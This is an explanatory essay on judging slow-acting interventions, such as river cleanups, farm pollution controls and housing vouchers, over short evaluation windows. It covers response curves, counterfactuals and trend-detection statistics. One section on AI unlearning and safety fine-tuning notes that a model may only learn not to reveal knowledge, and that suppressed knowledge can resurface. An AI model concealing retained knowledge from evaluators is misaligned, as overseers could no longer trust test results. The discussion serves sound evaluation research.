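# Judging slow-acting interventions over short evaluation windows without controls

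## The problem: late effects, early verdicts and no comparison

An intervention is a deliberate change meant to improve an outcome, such as a river cleanup, a law, a diet or a further round of training for an AI model. Evaluating an intervention means working out how much of what happened afterwards it caused. Evaluators often have to do this long before the full effect has appeared, and without a comparable river, population or model that was left alone to show what would have happened anyway.

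Between 2009 and 2015, crews dredged the upper Hudson River in New York State to remove sediment contaminated with PCBs, industrial chemicals that accumulate in fish. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had forecast that five years after the dredging the fish would average 0.4 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram. EPA's *Final Third Five-Year Review Report for the Hudson River PCBs Superfund Site* (2025) gives the 2021 average as 0.71, and the agency put off ruling on whether the cleanup protects people until it had more years of data. In *EPA officials explain decision-making for Hudson River Superfund site cleanup* (Guerra, 2026), the agency's regional administrator still referred to that shortage of information.

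A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text of its own. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich altered one so that it would forget the Harry Potter books. Anyone can test such a model on the day the training ends by asking it about Hogwarts, so success could be announced at once, whereas the river was slow to reach its target. But later analyses found residual traces of the books, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) recounts.

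### What an effect is

The outcome is whatever the evaluator measures: PCBs in fish, deaths on the road, correct answers about a novel. An effect is a difference between two outcomes, and only one of them ever occurs. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook in the social sciences, define it as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened without the treatment. The second of these is the counterfactual. Written for a moment *t* after the intervention begins:

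effect(*t*) = observed outcome(*t*) − counterfactual outcome(*t*)

The counterfactual is easy to confuse with the baseline, which is the outcome as it stood before the intervention. A baseline is a measurement, and evaluators usually have one. The counterfactual belongs to the same date as the observed outcome, in a world where nobody intervened. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, calls it "an alternative history". An evaluator who subtracts the baseline gets the effect plus something else:

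observed(*t*) − baseline = effect(*t*) + [counterfactual(*t*) − baseline]

The bracket holds every change that was going to happen anyway.

In a hypothetical river, fish carry 2.0 units of a pollutant before dredging and 1.4 units five years after it. The pollutant was already washing out, so without dredging they would have carried 1.6 units at year five. Dredging has therefore lowered the level by 0.2 units, but an evaluator who compared it with the baseline would report a fall of 0.6, three times as much. By year twenty the fish carry 0.3 units and would have carried 1.2 without dredging, so the effect has grown to 0.9 units. An evaluator who stopped at year five would have measured less than a quarter of that, even knowing exactly what would have happened without dredging.

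The evaluation window is the period, or the number of trials, over which someone observes outcomes before giving a verdict. A short window leaves later outcomes out of the first term of the subtraction, while a missing control means the second term has to be guessed. Lengthening the window doesn't make that guess more accurate. In the invented river, the error from using the baseline as the second term is 0.4 units at year five and 0.8 at year twenty, though by then it is a smaller share of the total.

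A control is a comparable unit, observed over the same period, that did not receive the intervention. Evaluators use its outcome to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In July 1982, for instance, Arizona introduced severe penalties for drunk driving, and traffic deaths fell. El Paso, Texas, made no relevant change to its driving laws then and saw no comparable fall. El Paso can serve as a control because whatever else was affecting American drivers that summer was presumably affecting drivers there too.

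No control is a perfect substitute for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the intervention. Shadish and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which a substance toxic to the nervous system builds up in an infant's body. A restricted diet, begun in the first weeks of life and kept up, prevents the intellectual disability that otherwise follows. No infant can both have the diet and go without it at the same time. An evaluator could compare infants on the diet with similar infants off it, but these are different children. The evaluator could instead keep the same infants off the diet for three months and then start it, but by then they are older and some of the damage is permanent. Either comparison only approximates the counterfactual, and the evaluator has to ask how far off it is.

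The response curve is the graph of effect(*t*), the size of the effect at each time *t* after the intervention begins. The lag is the time between the intervention and a measurable change in the outcome. If the evaluation window is shorter than the lag, the evaluator sees no change.

### Why such studies are common

King and Behrman (2009), in *Timing and Duration of Exposure in Evaluations of Social Programs*, complained that work on impact evaluation had paid too little attention to how long after a programme starts it should be evaluated. In practice, the timing is often based on something other than how the programme's effects develop over time.

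The budget often determines how long an evaluation lasts. A funder pays for a fixed number of years and wants results before deciding on the next grant, so observation stops when the funding ends. Sometimes the law sets the deadline. The statute behind the Hudson cleanup requires periodic reviews for as long as pollution stays above levels safe for unrestricted use. The review was due when the agency had six years of fish data and thought it might need eight or more, so EPA (2025) announced a final review with an addendum to follow by 2027. In software, the release schedule limits the time for testing. A developer that has just finished training a model can test it for some weeks before customers get it, and those customers may then send it more prompts in a day than the testers wrote in total.

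Many interventions have no control group because they reach everyone at once. From 18 November 1989, a US federal law required every newly produced container of alcohol to carry a warning about drinking in pregnancy, so no part of the country could serve as a comparison. In *Quasi-Experiments*, a textbook chapter, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) describe how Hankin and colleagues tried to judge the law's effect by tracking the monthly drinking of 12,026 pregnant women at a Detroit clinic from September 1986 to September 1991. Their statistical analysis put the start of any impact about seven months after the law took effect. A delay made sense because older bottles without the warning had to sell first. The women showed no greater awareness of the labels until March 1990.

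The evaluation window in Detroit was long enough. An evaluator who stopped at six months would have found no benefit, and might even have reported harm, because drinking rose briefly as Christmas approached. But even after nearly two years, the counterfactual was uncertain. Drinking among these women seemed to be falling before the law, so the claimed effect was only a slight acceleration of that decline. That is weak evidence, and a longer series of the same kind would still have lacked a comparison.

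In other cases a control is possible but unethical. Nobody would withhold the diet from infants with phenylketonuria to get a cleaner study. The ethical problem also gets worse with time, as *Identifying the Impact Dynamics of a Small Farmer Development Scheme in Nicaragua* points out. A later evaluation gives farmers more time to benefit from a programme, but it typically also keeps the control group out for longer. The paper cites Barahona's argument that researchers should limit both the scale and the duration of any such exclusion.

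Waiting longer also makes an effect harder to attribute. Shadish and colleagues observe that the longer the gap between a treatment and the first sign of an impact, the more rival explanations become plausible, such as price changes, other new laws or a drought. A theory that predicts the lag in advance helps a great deal. We know from biology that a new contraceptive should affect the birth rate after about nine months, so a dip at nine months is much more persuasive than one at thirty. Without such a theory, an evaluator who has no control and simply waits longer will see more of the outcome but be less able to tell what caused it.

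### Delayed benefit and delayed failure

A short evaluation window can make an intervention look worse than it is by missing a delayed benefit, a real improvement that appears only after the window closes. It can also make an intervention look better than it is if there is a delayed failure, meaning that an early improvement is later lost or turns out to have flaws.

| | What an early study reports | What is true later |
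|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefit | Little or no improvement | A real improvement |
| Delayed failure | A clear improvement | The improvement has gone, or has gaps that the early tests missed |

Efforts to reduce farm pollution often take years to show benefits. *Practice change and water quality response* (2025), from Teagasc, Ireland's agricultural research agency, reports on 25 studies of river catchments where farmers had changed their practices. Seventeen found some improvement in the water. The improvements came 1 to 10 years after the change and took 4 to 20 years to detect statistically. A two-year study of one of the slower catchments would have found nothing, and its readers could not have told a slow success from a measure that was never going to work, so the likely mistake is to abandon a useful measure.

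When a failure is delayed, the evaluator's likely mistake is to trust a broken intervention. The effect may wear off. Shadish and colleagues call such an effect discontinuous, and note that it commonly drifts back towards the level or slope that preceded the intervention. Or the intervention may have had a flaw from the first day that the early tests did not cover, in which case it has not decayed and the evaluator has only learned more about it.

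### What is slow about an AI model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The new weights are in place once a training run ends, and they will be the same in ten years if nobody trains the model further, so an altered model does not change slowly the way a river can. But evidence of whether the change lasts through further training, and whether it covers rare cases, comes slowly.

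Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen data, known as the forget set. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave as intended. Both can pass a test soon after training. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that a test of forgetting has to ask about the same facts in many different wordings, because a model may fail on the exact prompts used in training and still answer a rephrased question. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, warn that knowledge developers think they have removed can resurface once a model is in use, for instance after harmless-looking further training.

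For a safety-trained model, the evaluation window is better measured in trials than in months. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 500 randomly chosen prompts will miss the fault about 95% of the time. Waiting a year and repeating the same 500 prompts would add almost no information.

A developer can copy a model before altering it and test the two side by side, which is impossible with a river. The comparison shows how the alteration changed the model's answers. This is a sound control for safety fine-tuning, where the main weakness is the short evaluation window. It is not enough for unlearning, because if the original model answers questions about the forget set and the altered one does not, the altered model may have lost the knowledge or may have learned not to reveal it.

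To tell these apart, the evaluator needs a different counterfactual: the model as it would have been had it never seen the forget set. The retrained reference model supplies it. Developers would have to train this model from scratch, by the same procedure, on all the original data except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match it. Their condition for approximate success is

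distance(unlearned model, retrained reference model) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Since training is partly random, the formal version compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce, rather than one model with another. Success here is a difference close to zero, while a successful cleanup should differ from its counterfactual as much as possible. It follows that fewer correct answers are not always better. A model that never read the Harry Potter books could still have picked up the name of the school from a newspaper, and a model that refuses every question about them is further from the reference than one that gets a few right.

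Yoon and colleagues would not count training a model to refuse as unlearning. A rule against helping with bombs is a policy about what the model should do, and someone has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it covers. No list of documents defines the right behaviour, so retraining the model without certain documents cannot define it either.

Where a forget set does exist, the obstacle is the computation needed to retrain the model without it. *Unlearning What Matters* calls retraining the gold standard but computationally prohibitive for modern language models. If developers could retrain whenever someone asked them to delete data, they would have little need for unlearning. Small experiments can include a retrained model for comparison. In TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, researchers teach a model facts about fictitious authors, try to remove some of those facts, and compare the result with models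 that never saw them. For a large model trained on much of the public internet, evaluators mostly rely on what *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls proxy metrics, which measure how badly the model now does on the forget set and how well it still does on everything else.

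## How an effect arrives, and how much of it a short window sees

How much of an effect an evaluator misses by stopping early depends on the shape of the response curve. To isolate this, we can assume the evaluator has a perfect control and so knows the counterfactual at every date. Any error then comes from the length of the evaluation window.

### The shapes of a response curve

In the simplest case, the effect is an immediate step. Closing a bridge cuts the traffic over it to zero that day, and traffic stays at zero until the bridge reopens. A one-week study would measure this effect as accurately as a ten-year study.

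With a pure delay, nothing happens for a while and then the whole effect arrives. The Detroit study of alcohol warnings allowed for something like this by setting the start of any effect at seven months after the law.

Many effects grow every month, but by a little less each time, until they level off. A short study of such an effect gets its direction right but underestimates its full size.

An intervention can make things worse before it makes them better. A hospital that adopts new record-keeping software may treat fewer patients while the staff learn to use it, and more patients afterwards. A study that ended while the staff were still learning would get even the direction of the lasting effect wrong. *Time Series Regression Models*, a textbook chapter on data collected over time, describes the opposite pattern, in which a special sale sets off a rush of buying and demand then falls below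 its usual level.

Finally, an effect can fade. The same chapter fits a curve to US airline traffic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were not an intervention but can be analysed with the same mathematics. Traffic that September was 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. On the fitted curve, the loss was about 20% a month later and under 8% after six months, and traffic had recovered by the end of 2003. An evaluator who used the average loss over the first three months, about 22%, as a forecast would have greatly overestimated the later losses.

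### A model of gradual response

Box and Tiao gave statisticians a general way to write these shapes as equations in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975), and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index. Their gradual curve needs only two numbers. Let *a* be the effect in the first month, and let δ (the Greek letter delta) be the share of each month's effect that carries over into the next, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then, in month *k*,

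effect(*k*) = δ × effect(*k* − 1) + *a*

The effect is *a* in the first month, *a* + δ*a* in the second, *a* + δ*a* + δ²*a* in the third, and so on. Adding up the series gives

effect(*k*) = *a*(1 − δ^*k*) / (1 − δ)

As the months pass, δ^*k* shrinks towards zero and the effect approaches a ceiling of *a*/(1 − δ).

A well-mixed lake behaves this way. Suppose a factory stops polluting the river that feeds the lake, and the river replaces 5% of the lake's water each month. Each month, 95% of the remaining old pollution stays in the lake. This is the curve with δ = 0.95, and its ceiling is 20 times the first month's effect.

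The lake has had 26% of its eventual improvement after six months, 71% after two years, and 95% after five. Evaluators often report an average over the whole window instead of the latest value, which understates the effect further because the average includes the first few months, when almost nothing had happened. Over the first six months, the average is only 16% of the final effect. If a six-month report used that average, a measure that will eventually cut pollution in half would appear as a cut of 8%.

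*Time Series Regression Models* also gives the half-life, the time the effect takes to reach half its ceiling, as log(0.5)/log(δ). The half-life is about three months when δ = 0.8 and 13.5 months when δ = 0.95, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

A short window would do little harm if the evaluator knew δ, because they could divide the six-month average effect by 0.16 to recover the final effect. But δ usually has to be estimated from the same few months of data, which contain very little information about it. The table compares two interventions with the same first-month effect.

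| Time since the start | Effect if δ = 0.95 | Effect if δ = 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.3*a* | 5.9*a* | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 14.2*a* | 21.4*a* | 1.5 |
| 60 months | 19.1*a* | 45.3*a* | 2.4 |
| Eventually | 20*a* | 100*a* | 5 |

The two effects differ by about 10% at six months, but one eventually becomes five times as large as the other. Even an effect that grew by *a* every month with no ceiling would have reached only 6*a* at six months. All three curves start out nearly straight because a ceiling matters little until a good deal of the effect has built up.

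In practice the problem is harder still, because the evaluator also has to estimate *a*. If the first-month effect of the faster intervention were 5% larger, the two curves would stay within about 5% of each other for the whole six months. Few measurements of a river or a labour market are precise enough to separate them. To estimate the ceiling, an evaluator needs information beyond the early outcomes, such as how quickly water passes through the lake.

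### Where the lag comes from in water

For farm pollution, Donald Meals and Steven Dressing traced the lag step by step in EPA's *Lag Time in Water Quality Response to Land Treatment* (2008), and later wrote a journal review of the subject with Davenport. They measure the lag from the point when farmers have put in enough treatment to be expected to reduce pollution. The public usually counts from the project's announcement, so its count also includes planning, which can take years.

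The new practice first has to start working. In the summer of 1997, a project in Vermont fenced livestock out of streams, and nutrients and faecal bacteria in the two streams it studied fell significantly within a year. Trees took much longer at the Stroud Preserve in Pennsylvania, where researchers planted a strip of forest to take up nitrate, a soluble form of nitrogen, from groundwater flowing to a stream. Drought and deer held the trees back, and the strip removed little nitrate until about ten years after planting.

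Soil can respond more slowly than trees. If a farmer stops adding phosphorus to a field that already holds decades' worth of it, rain will keep washing it out. EPA's note cites a model by Clausen and colleagues in which all phosphorus fertiliser stops on a heavily enriched field. The phosphorus in the runoff takes 32 years to get halfway to its new level and more than 100 years to get 90% of the way. This almost exactly matches Box and Tiao's gradual curve, on which a half-life of 32 years implies 106 years to reach 90%. A five-year study of this field would measure about a tenth of the final effect.

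For a field that starts with less phosphorus, however, the same model gives 11 years to the halfway point and 18 years to 90%. The gradual curve would have predicted about 37 years to 90%. The Box–Tiao formula is a useful first guess at how a store of pollution runs down, but it may not fit every store.

Next, the improvement has to travel from the field to the water that people care about. Dissolved phosphorus moves down a river fairly quickly. Phosphorus that clings to soil particles may take decades, because the particles settle on the riverbed and stay there until the next flood carries them further. Nitrate often seeps underground and moves at the speed of the groundwater. In one Pennsylvania watershed, nitrogen from the fields reached springs in two to three years, but the groundwater took 15 to 39 years to reach the stream channel.

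Lastly, the lake, bay or stream has to respond to the cleaner water. Between 1980 and 1991, better sewage treatment and handling of dairy manure reduced the phosphorus entering St. Albans Bay in Vermont. The bay did not improve significantly, because the mud at the bottom released old phosphorus into the water. This supply did not run down as researchers expected, and later work found enough left in the mud to feed algae for many years.

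The lags that Meals and Dressing report vary widely with what is being measured.

| Outcome | Main reason for the lag | Reported lag |
|---|---|---|
| Faecal bacteria | Bacteria die off once fresh waste stops arriving | Months |
| Nutrients dissolved in runoff | Short journey with little storage | Hours to months in transit |
| Phosphorus stored in soil | Crops and rain remove it slowly | 11 to 32 years for half the change, in a model |
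| Sediment and the phosphorus attached to it | Particles settle and move again with each flood | Years to decades |
| Nitrate in groundwater | Water moves slowly underground | About 10 years typically around Chesapeake Bay, 50 to 100 years in coastal Delaware |
| Stream animals | Species need time to return | Within 3 years for invertebrates in one Vermont project, longer than the monitoring for fish |

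A fast response can also reverse quickly. In two inlets in Washington State, bacteria in the shellfish beds fell soon after farms improved their handling of animal waste, and rose just as fast when their handling got worse again. An evaluator who stopped measuring after the initial drop would have missed the later rise.

### Old nitrogen in the Mississippi

Crops do not take up all the nitrogen that farmers apply. Some of the surplus stays in the soil or seeps into groundwater and can leak into rivers long afterwards. *Biogeochemical time lags may delay responses of streams to ecological restoration* warns that such processes may delay the recovery of streams for decades. It also warns that groundwater increasingly delays the response to controls on phosphorus as well as nitrate.

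The age of the water gives some idea of how long this takes. Shallow groundwater around Chesapeake Bay ranges from less than a year to more than 50 years old. Scientists there estimated that if all nitrogen applications stopped, nitrate in the groundwater feeding streams would halve in about five years but would not level off until about 2040. The younger water clears first and the older water much later, so no single value of δ would describe the decline well.

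Nitrogen from the Mississippi basin feeds algae in the Gulf of Mexico, and when the algae die and decay they use up the oxygen that fish need. Scientists put the necessary cut in the river's nitrogen load at 60%. According to the University of Waterloo's *Land-use legacies create time lags to water quality improvements*, more than 85% of the nitrogen comes from inputs in past years. On that estimate, even a complete halt to fertiliser would at first remove less than 15% of it. Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu (2018) calculated in *Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals in the Gulf* that a 60% cut would take 30 years even if farms added no more nitrogen.

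Ballard (2019) and four co-authors replied that the data could not support a figure like that. They modeled the same record of nitrogen in the river, from 1955 to 2014, in a very simple way, using only rainfall and the nitrogen surplus added up over some number of past years. Totals covering anything from 4 to 28 years matched the record at least as well as the original model, which explained 67% of the variation. One version, with eight years of nitrogen and two of rain, explained 72%. If old nitrogen took decades to come out, a model that added up only a few years should have done badly.

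This is the same problem as with δ = 0.95 and δ = 0.99, but in a real river with a sixty-year record. Nitrogen inputs to the basin mostly rose or held steady over that period, going from 23.2 kilograms per hectare in 1987 to 31.4 in 2012. There had never been a large, lasting cut in inputs, so even a record that long couldn't show how the river would respond to one.

In the *Response to Comment on "Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals"* (2019), the original researchers objected that the simple model ignored both how watersheds work and other evidence for lags of decades. The objection is fair, because a model can fit past data well and still leave out the process that will control the recovery. But Ballard and co-authors also had physical evidence. Much of the river's nitrogen comes from fields with buried drainage pipes, and those fields seem to respond within a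 few years. Some of the basin would probably recover quickly and some very slowly, but we can't tell the proportions from the record.

How long an effect takes to arrive affects how people judge cleanups that appear to have failed. In *Managing nitrogen legacies to accelerate water quality improvement*, Basu, Van Meter and colleagues observe that billions of dollars of conservation spending have brought minimal improvement in water quality, and they attribute this partly to stored nitrogen. They may well be right, but people could also use a thirty-year lag to excuse a programme that was never going to work, and nobody could disprove the excuse for decades.

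### What happened in 25 catchments

The review that Teagasc summarised, in which 17 of 25 catchment studies found benefits, offers some evidence on how often delay is the right explanation. The full version, *Effects of agricultural land management changes on surface water quality* by Melland, Fenton and Jordan, explains how they counted the 1 to 10 years that benefits took to occur and the 4 to 20 years that researchers took to detect them.

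The 1 to 10 years are counted from when farmers had adopted the new practices fully, or at least widely enough to matter. Adoption took from six months to 14 years, and it was no faster where the law required it. The wait from the start of the policy was therefore longer than the headline range suggests. The 4 to 20 years usually cover the whole measurement period, which in many studies began some years before the change. In a study by Jaynes and colleagues, nitrate responded 1.5 years after farmers changed their use of fertiliser, but the researchers needed 3.5 years of data to distinguish the decline statistically from ordinary variation.

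Larger catchments tended to respond more slowly, but the correlation between size and response time was only 0.43 after the reviewers removed one outlier. EPA's note describes a similar pattern in its own monitoring programme, where projects in small watersheds were more successful at documenting improvements within seven to ten years than projects in large ones.

The range of 1 to 10 years probably understates the lag, because it comes from studies that found a benefit before they ended. A catchment that needed 25 years would most likely have counted as having no benefit. The reviewers accept that other catchments may take longer.

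Some of the failures were not caused by lag. On the Mackinaw River in Illinois, researchers monitored the water for seven years after farmers put in grassed channels and strips of vegetation along streams, and found no change in nitrate, phosphorus or sediment. The measures were meant to stop pollution running off the surface, but much of it was leaving through drains under the fields, and another seven years would not have changed that. In other catchments, researchers could not tell whether the measures were ineffective or just slow.

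The verdict can also depend on which outcome the evaluator picks. In the Waiokura catchment in New Zealand, phosphorus and sediment fell by 25 to 40% after farmers changed their practices. Nitrogen got worse because the farms were using more fertiliser and bringing in more feed. The insects and other small animals in the stream showed no change after five years, which the researchers attributed partly to the study being short and partly to a lack of sensitive species upstream to recolonise it.

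### Moving to Opportunity

Most river studies leave some doubt about what would have happened without the intervention, and about whether the study ran long enough. Randomising largely removes the first doubt, but a randomised experiment can still end too early, whether it tests a housing programme or a new feature on an online platform.

Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 families in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. All had children and lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of five large cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first received a voucher towards private rent that, for the first year, they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. The second received an ordinary housing voucher, and the third, the control group, received no voucher. Because the lottery assigned the groups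 at random, the control group's later outcomes are a good estimate of what would have happened to the other families without the vouchers.

Early studies found that moving improved adults' health and wellbeing and made families safer. But they consistently found no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older children, which suggested that neighbourhoods might matter less for economic success than many people had thought.

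The younger children had not yet started work. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, followed them through tax records up to 2012. They focused on children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, and eight on average. A child who was eight in 1996 turned 21 in 2009, so a study that ended in 2008 could not have measured that child's adult earnings even with perfect data.

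By their mid-twenties, the children whose families had been offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group. Only 48% of those families had used the voucher, and for the children who moved, the estimated gain was $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average income. The offer also raised college attendance by 2.5 percentage points, from 16.5%.

Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery did no better and may have done slightly worse, with an estimated income $967 lower, though that difference could easily be chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different place disrupts a child's life, for example through the loss of friends, but also brings a benefit that grows with each year of childhood spent there. A child who moves at fifteen may have too little time left for the benefit to outweigh the disruption, unlike one who moves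 at eight. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the children who moved youngest also spent the longest in their new neighbourhoods, and moving may simply do more harm to teenagers.

The early studies had as sound a control group as the later one, but they missed a large benefit, partly because they ended too soon. Chetty and colleagues also found no effect when they used only the data available up to 2008 and put children of all ages together. To find the benefit, they needed the later years and had to look at the younger children separately, since an average over all ages mixes the younger children's gains with the older children's possible losses.

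Splitting a sample after the fact is risky, because a researcher who tries enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by luck. Before returning to the data, Chetty and colleagues guarded against this by deciding to look at younger children, based on a separate study of more than five million families. They also ran a test that allowed for all the subgroups earlier researchers had tried, and found less than a 1% probability of results this strong if the vouchers had no effect on young children.

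The parents' earnings showed no gain at first and none later, even as they spent more years in less poor areas. The early studies had found no economic benefit for anyone, and evaluators could not have told from the earnings data they had then that the youngest children would later benefit economically while their parents would not.

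## How long it takes to tell a slow change from noise

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the counterfactual at every date, including how each storm and dry spell would have affected the water. Real evaluators have only the readings, which also vary for reasons unrelated to the intervention. A slow improvement can therefore be under way for years before they can distinguish it from that variation, as in the nitrate study by Jaynes and colleagues.

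### A river measured every month

Suppose a scientist measures a pollutant in a river once a month. Without any intervention, the level would stay at 100 units on average. A cleanup lowers it by 0.5 units a year. A straight line describes the early years of a gradual response fairly well.

The readings scatter around that line. Some of the scatter is seasonal, and the scientist can estimate and remove it. The rest is noise. Its typical size, the standard deviation σ (sigma), is 10 units in this river, so about two-thirds of the readings fall within 10 units of the line. After five years the cleanup has lowered the level by 2.5 units, a quarter of σ.

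Averaging many readings would cancel most of the noise if each month's error were independent of the last. Often it isn't, since a wet winter can keep a river's readings high for months. This tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other is autocorrelation. A simple model of it has one number, φ (phi), the correlation between one month's noise and the next:

noise this month = φ × noise last month + a new random disturbance

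If φ = 0.5, a reading that is 20 units too high will on average be followed by one that is 10 too high the next month and 5 too high the month after. An evaluator who started measuring in the first month would see the pollution falling, with or without a cleanup.

### The number of years needed

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly data that an evaluator needs in order to detect a steady trend with 90% probability:

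n = [(3.3σ / |b|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here *b* is the true trend per year, in the same units as σ. The formula comes from asking how far noise can tilt a straight line fitted to the readings. The typical error in the fitted slope, its standard error, is approximately

standard error = σ × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) / n^(3/2)

More noise makes the error larger, so σ is in the numerator. The record length, *n*, is raised to the power 3/2 because extra years reduce the error in two ways. They add readings, and averaging more readings shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√*n*. They also spread the readings over a longer period, so the same errors tilt the line less, in proportion to 1/*n*.

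The square root accounts for autocorrelation. Readings *k* months apart have a correlation of φ^*k*, and summing these correlations in both directions gives 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 the total is 3, so in a long record three monthly readings carry about as much information as one independent reading.

The 3.3 comes from how large a trend must be for an evaluator to have a 90% chance of detecting it. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, which would happen about 5% of the time from noise alone. If the true trend were exactly two standard errors, the evaluator would detect it only half the time, because the estimate would fall below that threshold the other half. Raising the chance to 90% requires a true trend about 1.3 standard errors larger, or 3.3 in total. Setting *b* equal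 to 3.3 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

For the invented river, with σ = 10%, *b* = 0.5% a year and φ = 0.5, Weatherhead and colleagues' method gives a detection time of 23.4 years. Without autocorrelation, it would be 16.3 years. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independent readings would therefore stop seven years too early, with slightly less than an even chance of having detected the trend. Detecting a trend of 0.1% a year in the same river would take almost 69 years.

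Many evaluators can't choose how long to wait, but they can use the same formula to find the smallest trend they are likely to detect in a fixed window. With five years of data from this river, the pollutant would have to fall by about 5% a year, or about a quarter over the whole window, for the trend to have a 90% chance of detection. That annual rate is ten times the cleanup's actual effect.

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A five-year study with 90% power to detect a trend of 5% a year has hardly any power to detect a trend of 0.5% a year.

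| Years of monthly data | Trend with a 90% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a trend of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% a year | 6% |
| 10 | 1.8% a year | 15% |
| 15 | 1.0% a year | 39% |
| 20 | 0.6% a year | 73% |

The 6% in the first row is barely more than the 5% chance of a significant result if the cleanup had done nothing. A five-year study of this river would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the cleanup was working, whatever the result. The EPA has the same problem with its fish data from the Hudson.

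An evaluator can sometimes detect a change sooner by choosing a less variable outcome or place, but not if the intervention has too little effect on it. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measure ultraviolet radiation, and estimated that a trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But they expected a larger trend in Detroit, because the ozone layer had thinned more at that latitude. The trends they expected would take 26 years to detect in Detroit and 30 in Tucson.

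### Changed instruments and other sudden shifts

Over twenty years, somebody will probably replace the instrument, move the sampling point or switch laboratories. Any of these can make the readings jump to a new level and stay there. If the evaluator knows when the jump happened but not how large it was, they have to estimate its size from the same data, which leaves less information for estimating the trend.

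Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump in the record delays trend detection most when it comes halfway through, lengthening the wait by roughly 50%. In one of their examples, detecting a trend of 1% a year takes 11.9 years without a jump, 15.7 if the jump comes a quarter of the way through, and 18.9 if it comes in the middle.

Ignoring the shift is worse, because the jump then becomes part of the fitted trend. With no autocorrelation, a jump of 5% in the middle of a ten-year record adds a false trend of 0.75% a year, more than the real effect in our river. This seems to have happened in Albuquerque, where a straight line fitted to the ultraviolet readings from 1978 to 1990 fell by 0.85% a year, four times its standard error. Once the analysis allowed for a sudden drop of about 9% in September 1986, the trend became a rise of 0.10% a year, well within the noise. Weatherhead and colleagues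 did not know what caused the drop.

The usual remedy is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while. If the overlap measures the jump between their readings accurately, the evaluator can subtract it and lose almost nothing. Changing the instrument on the day the intervention starts is unwise, because if both produce an immediate step, no amount of later data from that site can separate them.

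### How much persistence to assume

To use the formula when planning a study, an evaluator needs estimates of σ and φ. A few years of readings are enough to estimate σ fairly well, but φ takes much longer, and planners rarely have a long record. At Tateno, an ozone station in Japan, the estimated φ was 0.32, which implied a wait of 13.6 years to detect a trend of 0.3% a year. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that if this φ had come from only two years of data, the 95% range for the wait would run from 9 to 20 years. Five years of data would narrow it to between 11 and 17. A funder told that detection will take about 14 years therefore needs to know how φ was estimated to judge how reliable that figure is.

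The model of autocorrelation may also be wrong. With φ = 0.5, the correlation between readings a year apart is about 0.0002, so the model assumes that a disturbance to a river or an atmosphere has almost no effect a year later. In some series, weak correlations last much longer. Vyushin, Fioletov and Shepherd (2007), in *Impact of long-range correlations on trend detection in total ozone*, found such persistence in satellite records of the ozone layer over most of the world. In the northern middle and high latitudes, accounting for it made the trend about 1.5 times as uncertain as the simple model implied, and moved the expected date for detecting the layer's recovery from about 2030 to about 2045.

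Their main analysis tied the long-term trend to the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere and treated a sharp dip in ozone during the early 1990s mostly as noise. They also tried fitting two straight lines that met in 1996. This made much of the dip and rebound part of the trend, and a recovery was already on the verge of detection in data that ended in 2005. They called this interpretation controversial. Both analyses used the same satellite measurements, but the date of detection moved by decades depending on which changes the researchers counted as noise.

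### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose the five-year study of our river estimates that pollution is falling by 0.4% a year, with a standard error of about 1.5%. The result is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't show the cleanup had no effect. The 90% confidence interval, the range of trends reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 2.9% a year to a rise of 2.1%, which leaves room for a cleanup several times more effective than the real one.

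Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, say that one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature is to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no meaningful effect. The study may instead have been too small or too noisy to find one. To tell these cases apart, they recommend equivalence testing. The evaluator decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. In practice this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range of effects too small to matter.

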